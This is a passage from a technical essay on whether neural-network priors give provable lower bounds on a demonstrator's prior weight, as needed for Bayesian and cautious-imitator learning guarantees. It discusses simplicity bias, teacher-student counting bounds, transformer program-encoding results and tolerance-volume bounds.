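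Skalse concedes that the argument from the coding theorem is loose and doesn't identify the mechanism in any particular network. He accepts that SGD has a bias of its own, which depends on the step size, the batch size and the length of training, though he thinks it is small. He also accepts that the correspondence with Bayesian sampling holds only for some initial distributions and fails, for example, if all the weights start at zero. He regards much of the research on new architectures as an attempt to let networks "see" more kinds of functions, which would be unnecessary if every architecture already favoured all the simple ones.

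More recent experiments suggest that training can matter more than Skalse allowed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* estimates the typical accuracy of networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data, using networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the smallest network classified 28.5% of new images correctly when chosen this way and 58.7% when trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The difference in accuracy shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, so Skalse's approximation may be much better for large training sets.

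*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* varied the spread of the initial weights in networks that classify photographs. Under SGD with a low learning rate, one network's test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the spread, even though it always fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples. A well-tuned version of SGD reached 94.2% accuracy and removed the dependence. The spread is only one feature of the initial distribution, and the architecture may still favour the same functions. But a description of the prior at initialization may be of little use for understanding a network trained with the settings practitioners prefer.

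The remaining premise concerns the tasks. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* reports a similar bias in a network that sorts 100 images of digits into odd and even, where a single way of sorting them could have a probability as high as 0.05. The post argues that a prior favouring simple functions should suit real-world data, which are thought to have simple underlying descriptions. It acknowledges that the theory gives only an upper bound. The correct way to sort the images needs a large probability of its own, however probable the most common way is.

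Sterkenburg points out that Mingard, Rees and their colleagues also state their conclusion conditionally, saying that the network's bias would help explain generalization if it matches the simplicity of structured data. He thinks a Bayesian analysis is useful because it shows that the restrictive assumption is in the prior.

### When the demonstrator comes from the prior

Suppose the match were perfect, and each demonstrator's policy came from the network's own prior. For a deterministic policy f, the plain Bayesian learner's total log loss is log2(1/P(f)). Its average over demonstrators is therefore

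Σ P(f)·log2(1/P(f)),

which is the entropy of the prior. No other prior would give a lower average, so this is the best case for the learner.

The average of log2(1/P(f)) may still be large when f is drawn from P. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven-input network. If that curve is extended to all 2^128 functions, log2(1/P(f)) is spread almost evenly between 6.5 and 134.5 bits. Its average, which is the entropy of P, is then about 70 bits, compared with 128 for a uniform prior. Only about 11% of random networks compute a function with a weight of at least 2^(−20). These figures depend on extending the curve far beyond the sample, but they illustrate that a function can be close to the bound and have a tiny weight, because the bound itself is tiny for complex functions.

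The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues gains even less. If its number of queries grows in proportion to 1/P(f), as in Christiano's hard case, the average over demonstrators is proportional to

Σ P(f)·(1/P(f)),

which is simply the number of functions with positive weight. For a network that can compute every function of seven inputs, this is 2^128, exactly what a uniform prior gives. Very rare demonstrators dominate the average, so most would need far fewer queries. But the programmers have to choose α before they know which kind they have. To include 99% of demonstrators on the fitted curve, they would need an α below about 2^(−133), before allowing for any chance of failure.

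The gap is less of a concern if real demonstrators are simple as well as typical, provided that the prior generates them. In the network with the narrow spread of weights, each level of complexity has roughly the same total probability. If a simple level has 1% of the total, then at most about 100 × 2^(−19), or 0.02%, of that level's probability can be 20 or more bits below the bound. A demonstrator drawn from that level would almost certainly have a weight within 20 bits of the bound.

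### When the demonstrator comes from somewhere else

Let Q be the distribution that real demonstrators come from, which is not that of randomly initialized networks, and let D be the set of functions at least 20 bits below the bound. The theorem limits P(D) to about 2^(−19), but it doesn't limit Q(D), which could be 1 if, for example, all the demonstrators were parity checkers.

This can happen with something as simple as a biased coin. Alaskandarani and Dingle cite a result that the most and least probable outputs of such a coin are also its simplest. Suppose the learner's prior is a coin that makes each output bit 0 with probability 0.9. A string of twenty 0s then has a probability of about 12%, and a string of twenty 1s has a probability of 10^(−20). If the demonstrators use a coin with the opposite bias, their most common string is twenty 1s, which is the least likely string under the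 learner's prior.

For a demonstrator in D, the damage depends on the learner. If a policy has a complexity of 30 bits but a true weight of 2^(−50), the plain Bayesian learner loses 50 bits instead of 30, which may be tolerable. For the cautious imitator, the 20-bit shortfall means, as in the earlier table, that either the guarantee fails or the query bound grows by a factor of about 10^24.

The typicality argument works if we assume that Q isn't too different from P. If there is a constant C such that Q(f) ≤ C·P(f) for every function f, then Q(D) ≤ C·P(D). With C = 1,000, the probability that a demonstrator is in D is at most 1,000 × 2^(−19), or about 0.2%. With C above 2^19, about 524,000, the inequality no longer limits Q(D).

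But this assumption is itself a dominance condition, with Q as the true distribution, P as the mixture and 1/C as the guaranteed fraction. If there is only one possible demonstrator, Q gives her policy a probability of 1, and the assumption becomes P(f) ≥ 1/C, which is the lower bound on its prior weight that the programmers were missing.

With many possible demonstrators, C must be large enough for the worst of them. Suppose one demonstrator in a million checks the parity of 64 bits. In an infinitely wide random network, parity has a probability of at most 2^(−64), so C must be at least 10^(−6) × 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^13. The limit on Q(D) is then useless, even though the other 999,999 demonstrators may be typical. The programmers could leave out the parity checkers and accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but they would have to know how common such exceptions are. If they knew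 Q that well, they could use it as the prior instead of the network's.

A useful claim about typicality must therefore be about Q. It also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than the original theorems, which apply to a particular demonstrator with a known minimum weight. Typicality covers all but a small fraction of demonstrators, and the one at hand may be in that fraction.

### Evidence about real demonstrators

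Good test accuracy is weaker evidence for typicality than it looks. It shows that the network has found a function that agrees with the target on most inputs, but the target itself may have far less prior weight than that function. Researchers may also favour benchmarks on which networks make progress. Even among image tasks, how well simplicity bias suits the task seems to vary. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the role of simplicity bias in different types of task rather than concluding simply that it helps.

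The experiments with two-valued weights allow a slightly sharper test. If the network's prior had generated the labels, an ideal Bayesian predictor would have the lowest possible average error rate, and a random network that fits the training data would have at most twice that rate. No method could then average less than half the random network's error rate. With 600 digits, the smallest network in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* had an error rate of 25.0% with random weights and 11.5% after gradient descent, which is slightly less than half. A wider network also fell narrowly below the limit, but a deeper one didn't, and none of the three did on pictures of clothing. The limit applies to an average over many labellings, so a narrow breach on one of them is only a hint that handwritten digits are not a typical draw from the prior.

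A learner can also check its own forecasts during imitation. If the prior generated the demonstrator, answers the learner gives a 90% probability should be right about 90% of the time, and its log loss should stay close to the expected value. A loss that stays above that value is evidence against typicality. Passing the test is less informative, because the loss gives only another upper bound on the prior weight of the demonstrator's function. After a loss of L bits, the functions that agree with all the answers so far have a combined prior weight of 2^(−L), and the demonstrator's function is one of them, so its weight is at most 2^(−L).

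The most direct approach would be to collect rules that people and programs actually follow, whether or not networks learn them well, and estimate each rule's prior weight. This is feasible for simple rules with a handful of inputs. If none of 300 such rules were in D, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of demonstrators of that kind are. Lowering that figure to one in a million would take about three million rules. The result would also apply only to the architecture and kind of demonstrator surveyed.

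For software demonstrators, I would expect such a survey to find many exceptions.

Programmers use checksums, hash functions and encryption because changing one input bit changes the output, often unpredictably, whereas wide random networks tend to ignore small changes. Running the demonstrator on a general-purpose computer does not help either. Alaskandarani and Dingle note that a computer that only folds RNA sequences will still produce simple outputs with very low probability, because the probabilities depend on which programs it runs. They recommend expecting low-probability simple outputs by default in real-world applications.

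People who choose by feel, like the travel agent, may be closer to what random networks compute, because small changes in a client's request probably lead to small changes in her answers. But people also follow written procedures, and the clerk who computes a parity check is no more typical of what those networks compute than software that does the same check.

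## The view that a lower bound can be proved for suitable networks

The demonstrator's typicality would matter much less if we could prove a lower bound on the prior probability of her particular policy. A simple approach is to find one setting of the network's weights that computes her policy, then identify which weights must keep their exact values for the network to compute it whatever values the others take. If m weights must be exact, and every weight independently takes one of Q equally likely values, then a random network computes the policy with probability at least Q^(−m). Other settings that compute the same policy can only raise this probability.

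The bound of 2^(−64,000) for the seven-input network came from the crudest version of this count, in which every weight must have an exact value. To improve the bound, we have to show that most of the weights can change without affecting the output.

### Counting the weights that matter

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use this count to explain why a network can learn from fewer examples than it has weights. Their learner draws random networks until one of them classifies every training example correctly. The correct labels come from a "teacher", which is a small network. The learner's own network, the "student", has the same number of layers but more units in each. Let p̃ be the probability that a random student agrees with the teacher on every input that can occur. If p̃ is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5, the student that the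 learner settles on has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of training examples is larger than

(ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

A student that agrees with the teacher fits any training set, and it takes about 1/p̃ draws on average to find one. The learner is therefore choosing from roughly 1/p̃ networks, all drawn independently of the data. A network with an error rate of at least ε classifies N independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Once N is well above ln(1/p̃)/ε, it is unlikely that any of the 1/p̃ networks has such an error rate and still fits all the examples. The term with δ allows for bad luck.

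To use the formula, we need a lower bound on p̃. For example, a student network might have 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no threshold terms. If each weight has four possible values, including zero, it takes 2 bits to specify. If the teacher has five hidden units, the student computes the same function when five of its hidden units have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. Those 995 units then don't affect the output, whatever their incoming weights are.

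This fixes 50 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, for a total of 1,050 weights or 2,100 bits. The remaining 9,950 incoming weights are free. So p̃ is at least 2^(−2,100), whereas fixing all 11,000 weights would have taken 22,000 bits. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 29,300 training examples instead of about 305,000.

Only 110 of the 2,100 bits describe the teacher; the other 1,990 are needed to silence the student's 995 extra units. Any five of the 1,000 units could implement the teacher, in any order. If the teacher's units are all different and all in use, this raises the probability by a factor of about 10^15, which reduces the total by only about 50 bits.

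For fully connected networks with L layers, threshold terms and an activation function that maps 0 to 0, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

log(1/p̃) ≤ Σ (d_l*·d_(l−1) + d_l*)·log Q,

where the sum runs over the layers l = 1 to L. Here d_l is the number of units in the student's layer l, d_l* is the number in the teacher's, and d_0 is the number of inputs. A unit that copies one of the teacher's must have the right weight from every unit in the layer below, including a zero from each unit that has no counterpart in the teacher. In the example, threshold terms add six weights, or 12 bits.

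In deeper networks, those zeros become expensive. With 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and a teacher with 50 units in each, the bound is about 103,000 bits, although the teacher's own weights take up only about 6,300. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the cost by giving every hidden unit an extra parameter that multiplies its weighted input. If this parameter and the threshold are both zero, the unit is silent, and all its incoming and outgoing weights are free. The bound becomes

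log(1/p̃) ≤ Σ (d_l*·d_(l−1)* + 2d_l)·log Q,

which is about 14,100 bits in the same example. The cost still rises with the student's width, but only by two parameters for each additional unit.

Buzaglo and colleagues state their guarantee for independent examples, but the bound on p̃ doesn't depend on that assumption. These students agree with the teacher on every input, so a plain Bayesian learner with this prior loses at most 2,100 bits on the five-unit teacher, in whatever order the inputs arrive. This bound is useful only if there are many different inputs. If the ten inputs are binary, there are only 1,024 possible cases, and a learner that gave each answer probability one half would lose 1,024 bits, which is already less than the bound. If the inputs are measurements with many possible values, a learner could face millions of different cases, and a total loss of 2,100 bits would be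 excellent.

For real tasks, nobody knows how large the teacher has to be. Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from the accuracy of standard image classifiers. To account for ResNet18's 30% error rate on ImageNet, assuming 2-bit weights, they need a teacher with an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters. They can't confirm that such a teacher exists. If it does, then for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, the same formula gives a lower bound of about 2^(−554,000) on its prior weight. The programmers of a cautious imitator would have to set α below that bound.

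With continuous weights, the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues therefore assume that every training example lies at some minimum angle from the boundary where each of the teacher's units changes its response. A student unit then responds to these examples in the same way as the teacher's if its weights point in nearly the same direction, and the bound depends on the minimum angle instead of Q. On data without a built-in margin, they found angles close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantized weights.

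### Small networks and short programs

All of these bounds depend on how large a network the function needs, not on its Kolmogorov complexity. If a small network computes a function, the function is simple, because a list of the network's weights is a short description of it. But a function with a short program may still need a large network.

The clerk's parity check on records of 20 bits shows both what the count can do and where it stops. Let s be the number of 1s in a record. A network with 20 hidden ReLU units can compute max(0, s − k) for each k from 0 to 19. The sum

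−1 + 2·max(0, s) − 4·max(0, s − 1) + 4·max(0, s − 2) − …

then alternates between −1 and 1 as s increases, and is positive exactly when s is odd. All the weights are whole numbers between −19 and 4. For a student with 1,000 hidden units whose weights are random whole numbers from −32 to 31, the theorem fixes 1,421 weights at 6 bits each. Parity therefore has a prior weight of at least 2^(−8,526).

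That is a guarantee for a plain Bayesian learner. The full table of outputs has 1,048,576 bits, so the learner loses less than 1% of what it would lose by guessing each bit with a coin toss. But the number of fixed weights grows roughly as the square of the number of inputs, while the length of the program for parity hardly grows. The theorem therefore gives no constants β and c for which claim B holds.

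This method can't give a good bound for g_n, the improbable function from the counting argument. In any teacher that computes g_20, the weights to be fixed take up at least 1,048,576 bits.

A teacher narrower than its input is also limited in the functions it can represent. The output of the five-unit teacher with ten inputs depends only on five weighted sums of those inputs, so any change that leaves the sums the same leaves the output the same. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this matters less for image-processing networks, whose input has only three colour channels, and that extra depth can make up for narrow layers.

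In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) take the result as partial support for the view that modern networks resemble Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Small feed-forward networks can encode small Boolean circuits, and adding a loop and an external memory turns circuits into universal machines. But they write that narrow networks are "not quite the same as short programs", and it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs.

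### Networks that can run programs

The same count applies to a universal machine, except that no bits are needed to silence the parts it doesn't use. Suppose that all its programs are exactly T bits long and that fair coin tosses determine the bits. If a policy has a program of K bits, the machine never reads the other T − K bits, so they can be anything. At least 2^(T−K) of the 2^T programs then compute the policy, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−K).

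Lucius Bushnaq asks whether a neural network could have this property in *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post on singular learning theory and algorithmic information theory written at the AI company Goodfire. The question goes back to an informal exchange between Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. Bushnaq suggested that simple functions occupy exponentially more of weight space if the network can act as "a vaguely passable approximation" of a universal machine with limited computing power. Dmitry objected that what training can find matters more than what the prior favours, and gave parity as an example. Bushnaq agreed, but the objection doesn't affect an ideal Bayesian learner.

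In the later post, Bushnaq starts with a universal machine that has limited memory and must stop after a fixed number of steps. A Bayesian mixture over its programs loses at most K bits more than any K-bit program that runs within those limits. Switching universal machines still adds only a constant to this bound, provided the new machine has enough extra time and memory.

He then makes two conjectures about replacing the machine with a neural network. Conjecture 1 is that the machine predicts about as well as the network, apart from a penalty for the length of the description of the network and its weights. He thinks something like this is true because a machine with enough computing power can simulate a network to any desired precision.

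Conjecture 2 goes in the direction that an imitation guarantee needs. For any program that runs on the bounded machine, a Bayesian learner with the network's prior would lose at most K bits more than the program, plus the number of bits needed to specify the machine in the network's weights and an allowance for limited precision. The second term depends on the machine and the network but not on the program, so it acts as a constant. The conjecture would follow from claim B with β = 1, if K counts only programs that finish within the time and memory limits. (What Bushnaq actually proves for networks is a bound based on the share of weight space that nearly matches a given function.)

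He thinks Conjecture 2 is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a neural network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random coefficients would favour the same functions as random programs. The perceptron is a definite counterexample because it can't compute XOR.

Architectures that can simulate the bounded machine are a more promising case. These include recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves, and transformers that use chain of thought, which write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq originally expected this ability to be sufficient, but his attempt to prove the conjecture for transformers failed. He hadn't tried to prove it for recurrent networks.

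Bushnaq's design stored the program in the transformer's feed-forward layers, with one ReLU neuron for each bit. When the program is short, many of these neurons are unused and must not disturb the computation. A neuron with a very negative threshold term never fires, so its other weights can take almost any value. But the threshold term has to stay very negative, and the incoming weights have to stay too small to outweigh it. The unused neurons' parameters are therefore nearly unconstrained, but the proof needs them to be completely unconstrained. Bushnaq reports that he kept getting a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length.

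Even a mild restriction can add many bits in a large network. Suppose that the network has 10,000 of these neurons and the program has 1,000 bits, each of which adds one bit to the total. If a random unused neuron is harmless with probability 0.93, each one adds about 0.1 bits, and the 9,000 unused neurons add about 940. The total is then 1,940 bits, a factor of 1.94. With a million neurons and the same program, the total would be about 106,000 bits and the factor about 106. On this simple count, the factor is constant only if the number of neurons grows in proportion to the length of the program.

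Another solution would be to use every bit of every weight to store the program, except in the weights that simulate the machine. Bushnaq thinks this may be even harder. He also leaves open the possibility that simulating a universal machine isn't enough, and that the architecture needs some further property nobody has identified.

### What a factor above 1 would cost

A proof with a constant factor in the exponent would still be valuable. Suppose that every policy with a K-bit program has a prior weight of at least 2^(−βK−c). By dominance, a plain Bayesian learner's regret is then at most βK + c bits. For a 1,000-bit program, raising β from 1 to 2 adds 1,000 bits to this bound, or a thousandth of a bit per action over a million actions.

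The factor matters much more for the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, because its query bound is effectively quartic in the inverse prior weight. For a policy with a 20-bit program and c = 0, the bound contains a factor of 2^80 if β = 1 and 2^160 if β = 2. If Cohen's more optimistic picture of the early phase is right, the imitator would need only about twice as many early observations.

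A theorem of this kind would also give the programmers a way to set α. If they could be confident that the demonstrator's policy has a program of at most K_max bits, they could use 2^(−βK_max−c) as the lower bound on the policy's prior weight. They would still have to establish K_max, but they could do that by studying the demonstrator.

### Choosing the prior for a transformer

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) instead stores the program in extra tokens placed before the transformer's ordinary input. Each token has an embedding, which is a list of adjustable numbers, and one of these numbers represents a bit of the program, with 1 for a one and −1 for a zero. The rest of the network acts as an interpreter, with each layer carrying out one step of a universal machine. The machine reads its program in one direction and stops after the last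 bit, so the network never reads the bits stored in later tokens. The numbers storing those bits can therefore take any value, unlike the parameters of Bushnaq's unused neurons.

The bits are only part of each embedding, though. The other entries must have particular values, which are the same for every token. If the network has room for a million tokens and all these entries are random, getting them right takes a number of bits proportional to a million, even when the program has only 20 bits. Shaw and colleagues avoid this by choosing the prior instead of using the usual random initialization.

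They aim to find the best way to compress a set of labels. They add the length of a description of the weights to the length of a description of the labels given those weights, and look for the setting of the weights with the smallest total. The prior determines the first length, since a setting with prior probability q takes log2(1/q) bits to describe. In their first construction, each program z corresponds to a setting with prior probability 2^(−|z|), where |z| is the program's length in bits, and all other settings have probability zero. The shortest description of weights that compute a function is then exactly as long as the function's shortest program within the network's time and memory limits.

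Shaw and colleagues' theorems are about the minimum total, and so about the single best setting of the weights. They also imply a lower bound on the function's prior weight, which can't be smaller than the probability of that setting. Under this prior, claim B holds with β = 1 and c = 0 for programs within the limits. This is consistent with the counting argument, which concerns complexity without such limits.

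The drawback of this prior is that the transformer contributes almost nothing. Drawing weights from it amounts to drawing a random program and translating it into weights, so a Bayesian learner could just as well use the program-length prior that Cohen and colleagues started from. The prior is also zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent little guidance.

The second construction is closer to an ordinary network. The prior for each weight is a mixture of bell curves, and weights in the same group share a mixture. The learner describes a probability distribution over weights rather than a single setting, and the description length is that distribution's KL divergence to the prior. All layers use the same weights, so additional layers don't increase the description length. For a weight that stores a bit, the prior can put one narrow curve at 1 and another at −1, with equal probability,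 so choosing one of them adds one bit. For weights that the network never reads, the learner keeps the prior, which adds nothing. The total is |z| bits plus a constant for the interpreter.

This result also gives a lower bound on prior probability. If the learner's distribution is the prior restricted to some set of weight settings, the KL divergence equals log2(1/q), where q is the prior probability of that set. Apart from the small spread of the bell curves, the construction has this form. If a function has a K-bit program, random weights from the same prior would therefore compute it with probability of about 2^(−K−c) or more. The prior has to favour the right values for the repeated parts of the embeddings, so it contains information about the interpreter but none about the program. Programmers could choose the prior before they knew anything about the demonstrator.

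This is the best support so far for the view that a suitable network can have the required lower bound. It relies on a specially designed prior and a specially designed use of the architecture, neither of which resembles a transformer at the start of normal training. Shaw and colleagues also analyse simpler ways to describe the weights. With a uniform description, which corresponds to choosing quantized weights at random, the bound grows with the maximum program length and the number of layers. Sharing weights between layers removes the dependence on the number of layers.

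If the learner can also match the number of extra tokens to the program, the bound becomes a constant multiple of |z| plus the logarithm of the maximum length. This corresponds to a β above 1. As a prior, this means drawing the number of tokens at random before drawing their embeddings, which adds about 20 bits if the maximum is a million. Suitable quantization reduces the factor on |z| to 1. Storing the program in the feed-forward layers gives a much worse bound, because the number of weights in that construction grows with the square of the program's length. A program of 1,000 bits could then require on the order of a million bits.

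Even with a suitable prior, training may not find the right weights. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity and tested them on strings outside the range of lengths used in training. Starting from random weights, a network trained with the bell-curve prior fitted all the training examples but was right on only 60.4% of the test strings, compared with 56.4% after ordinary training. Its weights took 2.8 million bits to describe, whereas a solution they built by hand took about 870 bits and made no errors. Because the prior adapts to the weights, we can't infer from the 870 bits how often a prior fixed in advance would produce parity. But the comparison does show that training missed a solution with a much shorter description.

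### The smallest weights that compute a function

Most networks are trained with a method called weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and it would be convenient if small weights already guaranteed a preference for short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and can extend their memory as they run. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step size and can't exceed a fixed maximum. If the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, the norm is just the number of nonzero weights. The theorem then states that the smallest number of nonzero weights that can compute a function f is asymptotically

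K(f) / log2 K(f).

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Listing the positions and values of a network's m nonzero weights is enough to describe it. Each position takes about log2 m bits, so the function has a program of about m·log2 m bits. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zeros and ones in a large matrix. Each 1 could be in many positions, so its position encodes many bits. A small circuit reads the matrix, and the rest of the network runs the program.

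"Asymptotically" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows, which here happens slowly. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but Musat's construction would use about 375,000 in the matrix alone, because it includes a correction that becomes negligible only for much longer programs.

Musat shows that if weight decay has the right strength and training finds the best possible solution, training would compress data about as well as the best short program as the task becomes more complex. This theorem is about the single best setting of the weights and gives no lower bound on how often random weights compute the function. When examples are independent, choosing one simple function that fits can be enough to learn well. Buzaglo and colleagues note that picking the most probable function that fits the data needs about as many examples as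 their random draw. But an imitator's examples are not independent, since each action can affect what happens next. In that setting, a predictor that always follows the single most probable policy can make a number of errors proportional to 1/w(π^d).

Small norms can't simply replace program lengths in a prior either. Suppose we give each function a weight that falls exponentially with its minimum norm. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and each would have a weight of about b^(−K/log2 K) for some base b. Because K/log2 K grows more slowly than K, the weights add up to infinity for every b, so they can't be probabilities.

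Musat also looks directly at what happens when weights are drawn independently from a single distribution and the network becomes infinitely large. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost every network produces no output. If the expected number grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero. He concludes that the equivalence between norm and complexity doesn't easily extend to an equivalence between priors.

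The second case doesn't rule out a useful lower bound, because a function's prior weight also includes the settings with large norms. Musat leaves open whether such distributions could give a sensible prior over programs. A network with many nonzero weights can still compute a simple function. For example, when the student with 1,000 hidden units copies the five-unit teacher, it typically has about 7,500 nonzero incoming weights that don't affect its output.

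## The view that near-matches to the demonstrator can supply the weight

Suppose the travel agent asks for a Michelin star with a probability of exactly 1/3, and a network represents this choice with one adjustable number, b, so that its probability of asking is 1/(1 + e^(−b)). Only b = −ln 2 gives exactly 1/3. If b comes from a continuous distribution, the chance of drawing that value is zero. The agent's policy then has a prior weight of zero, although it's about as simple as a random policy can be, so no lower bound like claim B can hold.

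Boolean functions avoid this problem because the final threshold gives the same function across whole regions of weight space. When a network outputs probabilities, almost any change to a weight that affects the output changes the policy slightly. Storing the weights with finite precision gives each available policy a positive prior probability, but a real person's policy is unlikely to match any of them exactly.

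But values of b near −0.693 give probabilities near 1/3, so a learner that relies on them will predict the agent almost as well as one that knows her policy. The remaining proposal is to add up the prior weight of all these near-matches and use the total in the guarantee in place of the exact policy's weight.

### A bound that tolerates small errors

Lucius Bushnaq proved a bound of this kind in the post he wrote at Goodfire. His learner receives an input, predicts a yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. Its prior is uniform over a box in weight space, although the proof also works for bell-shaped priors. We can choose any setting of the weights as a reference and a tolerance of ε bits. A near match is a setting whose base-2 log-probabilities differ from the reference's by at most ε for both labels on every possible input. The tolerance volume V is the share of the box that the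 near matches occupy.

The proof follows the derivation of dominance. The mixture's probability for a sequence of n labels is the average, over the whole box, of the probability that each setting gives to the sequence. Discarding every setting except the near matches can only lower this total. Each near match gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the reference's probability, and so gives the whole sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the reference's probability. The mixture's probability is therefore at least V·2^(−nε) times the reference's, and taking negative logarithms gives

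learner's loss ≤ reference's loss + nε + log2(1/V).

The argument doesn't depend on how the inputs arose. They can change abruptly halfway through, or depend on earlier answers, as they do when an imitator's actions affect what happens next. The reference doesn't have to be the true policy either. If no setting reproduces the demonstrator, the learner still does at most nε + log2(1/V) bits worse than any setting the network has. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a comparable result for Solomonoff's ideal predictor. On any data, its regret against another predictor is at most, up to a constant, the information about the data that is in the other predictor's code but not in the ideal predictor, so parts of the code that don't help predict those data don't add to the bound.

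Suppose a network matches its reference to within 0.001 bits per prediction whenever 500 of its weights each lie in a particular 1/256 of their range, and all the other weights are free. Confining each of the 500 weights takes 8 bits, so log2(1/V) is at most 4,000. Over a million predictions, the tolerance adds 1,000 bits, which makes the bound 5,000 bits, or 0.005 bits per prediction. Over 1,000 predictions, the bound is 4,001 bits, which is useless because giving each of two outcomes a probability of 1/2 every time would lose only 1,000 bits.

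We can choose the tolerance ε after fixing the number of predictions, n. A smaller ε reduces nε but also shrinks V. In the travel agent's case, if b is uniform between −4 and 4, a tolerance of 0.001 bits allows about 1/3,850 of the range. For a million predictions, the volume then contributes 12 bits and the tolerance 1,000. Reducing the tolerance to a millionth of a bit raises the volume's contribution to 22 bits but lowers the tolerance's to 1, so the total falls from 1,012 bits to 23.

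For the 500-weight network, adjusting the tolerance helps less at a million predictions, because 0.001 is already close to the best choice. At a billion predictions, the best tolerance is about a thousand times smaller, and the total is roughly 9,900 bits if the permitted ranges shrink in proportion to ε. The bound therefore keeps growing with the number of predictions, though only logarithmically. It would stop growing if the prior gave the exact policy positive weight.

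The bound no longer includes complexity. A function with a short program may have a tiny tolerance volume, and Bushnaq attempts to connect program length to tolerance volume in Conjecture 2, which is unproved.

### Average error and worst-case error

The tolerance volume resembles a quantity from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with redundant parameters. That quantity is the volume of the set of parameter settings whose KL divergence from the true label probabilities, averaged over the training distribution, is below ε. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With ε proportional to 1/n, specifying the set takes about λ·log2(n) bits.

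An average over the training distribution is enough if future inputs come from the same distribution. Bushnaq gives an example where they don't, a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then used indoors. Suppose that 100 of the 500 weights above affect only indoor pictures. The average-error volume leaves those weights free, which saves 800 bits, but it includes networks whose outputs on indoor pictures differ completely from the demonstrator's, which the worst-case volume excludes. If the programmers can rule out some inputs, such as images above a certain brightness, they can drop those inputs from the definition of a near match, which may enlarge V.

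When the reference is the true policy, a setting within ε bits of it on every label and input also has an average divergence of at most ε. The worst-case set therefore lies inside the average-error set and takes at least as many bits to specify. Bushnaq originally guessed the opposite, but a later version of his post corrects this and leaves open how many more bits the worst-case set usually takes.

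The difference can be substantial even when the inputs never vary. For the travel agent's single choice, an average divergence of 0.001 bits allows b to lie anywhere in about 1/50 of its range, so specifying it takes 5.7 bits instead of 11.9. This is because the divergence grows with the square of the error in b, while the difference in log-probability grows in proportion to the error itself. For plain prediction, an intermediate condition would be enough: if the divergence, averaged only over the labels, is at most ε on every input, the same bound holds for the learner's expected loss whenever the reference is the true policy.

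There is a reason to use the stricter, worst-case definition of a near match for an imitator. If the demonstrator takes some disastrous action with a probability of one in a billion, a policy could take it with a probability of 1 in 2,000, or 500,000 times as often, and still have a divergence of only 0.0007 bits. Under the worst-case definition, a near match would have to keep the probability within 0.07% of one in a billion.

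Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalize. He points out that a function with a low learning coefficient has a large volume but need not be simple. His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials up to degree four. The coefficient of x^4 is a product of five parameters, and the lower coefficients are products of fewer. Skalse claims that the model favours x^4 over the constant function 0 because more directions in parameter space leave x^4 unchanged. A commenter doubted this, noting that many parameter settings also give 0.

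A direct calculation supports the commenter. The functions 0 and x^4/2 differ only in the last coefficient, which is a product of five parameters. If all the parameters are uniform between −1 and 1, this product falls within 0.001 of 0 with a probability of about 0.18, and within 0.001 of 1/2 with a probability of about 0.00001. The constant function therefore has nearly 19,000 times the volume. But Skalse's general point still holds, because redefining the last coefficient as 1/2 minus the product exactly reverses the ratio, while 0 remains as simple as before.

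The commenter accepted that such models exist, but replied that the learning coefficient measures how hard a distribution is to represent within a given model, rather than its complexity in the abstract. A Bayesian guarantee depends on the former. Bushnaq's bound depends on the volume, however long the function's shortest program is, so Skalse's objection doesn't apply to it. Skalse also complains that singular learning theory relies on the limit of infinite data, where ordinary statistics already explains generalization. That doesn't apply either, because the tolerance bound holds for any n. His own explanation of generalization relies on claim B.

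### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Using the bound requires a value for V. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move through weight space in random directions. In each direction, they find how far they can go before the average KL divergence from the original network exceeds a threshold. They then combine these distances into an estimate of the volume of the surrounding region.

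With N weights, the calculation raises each distance to the Nth power, so the few directions with unusually long distances account for nearly all the volume. A random sample almost always misses them, and Scherlis and Belrose report that the plain estimate is usually "millions of orders of magnitude too small". They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they can get approximate curvature from values that Adam, a common training algorithm, already records.

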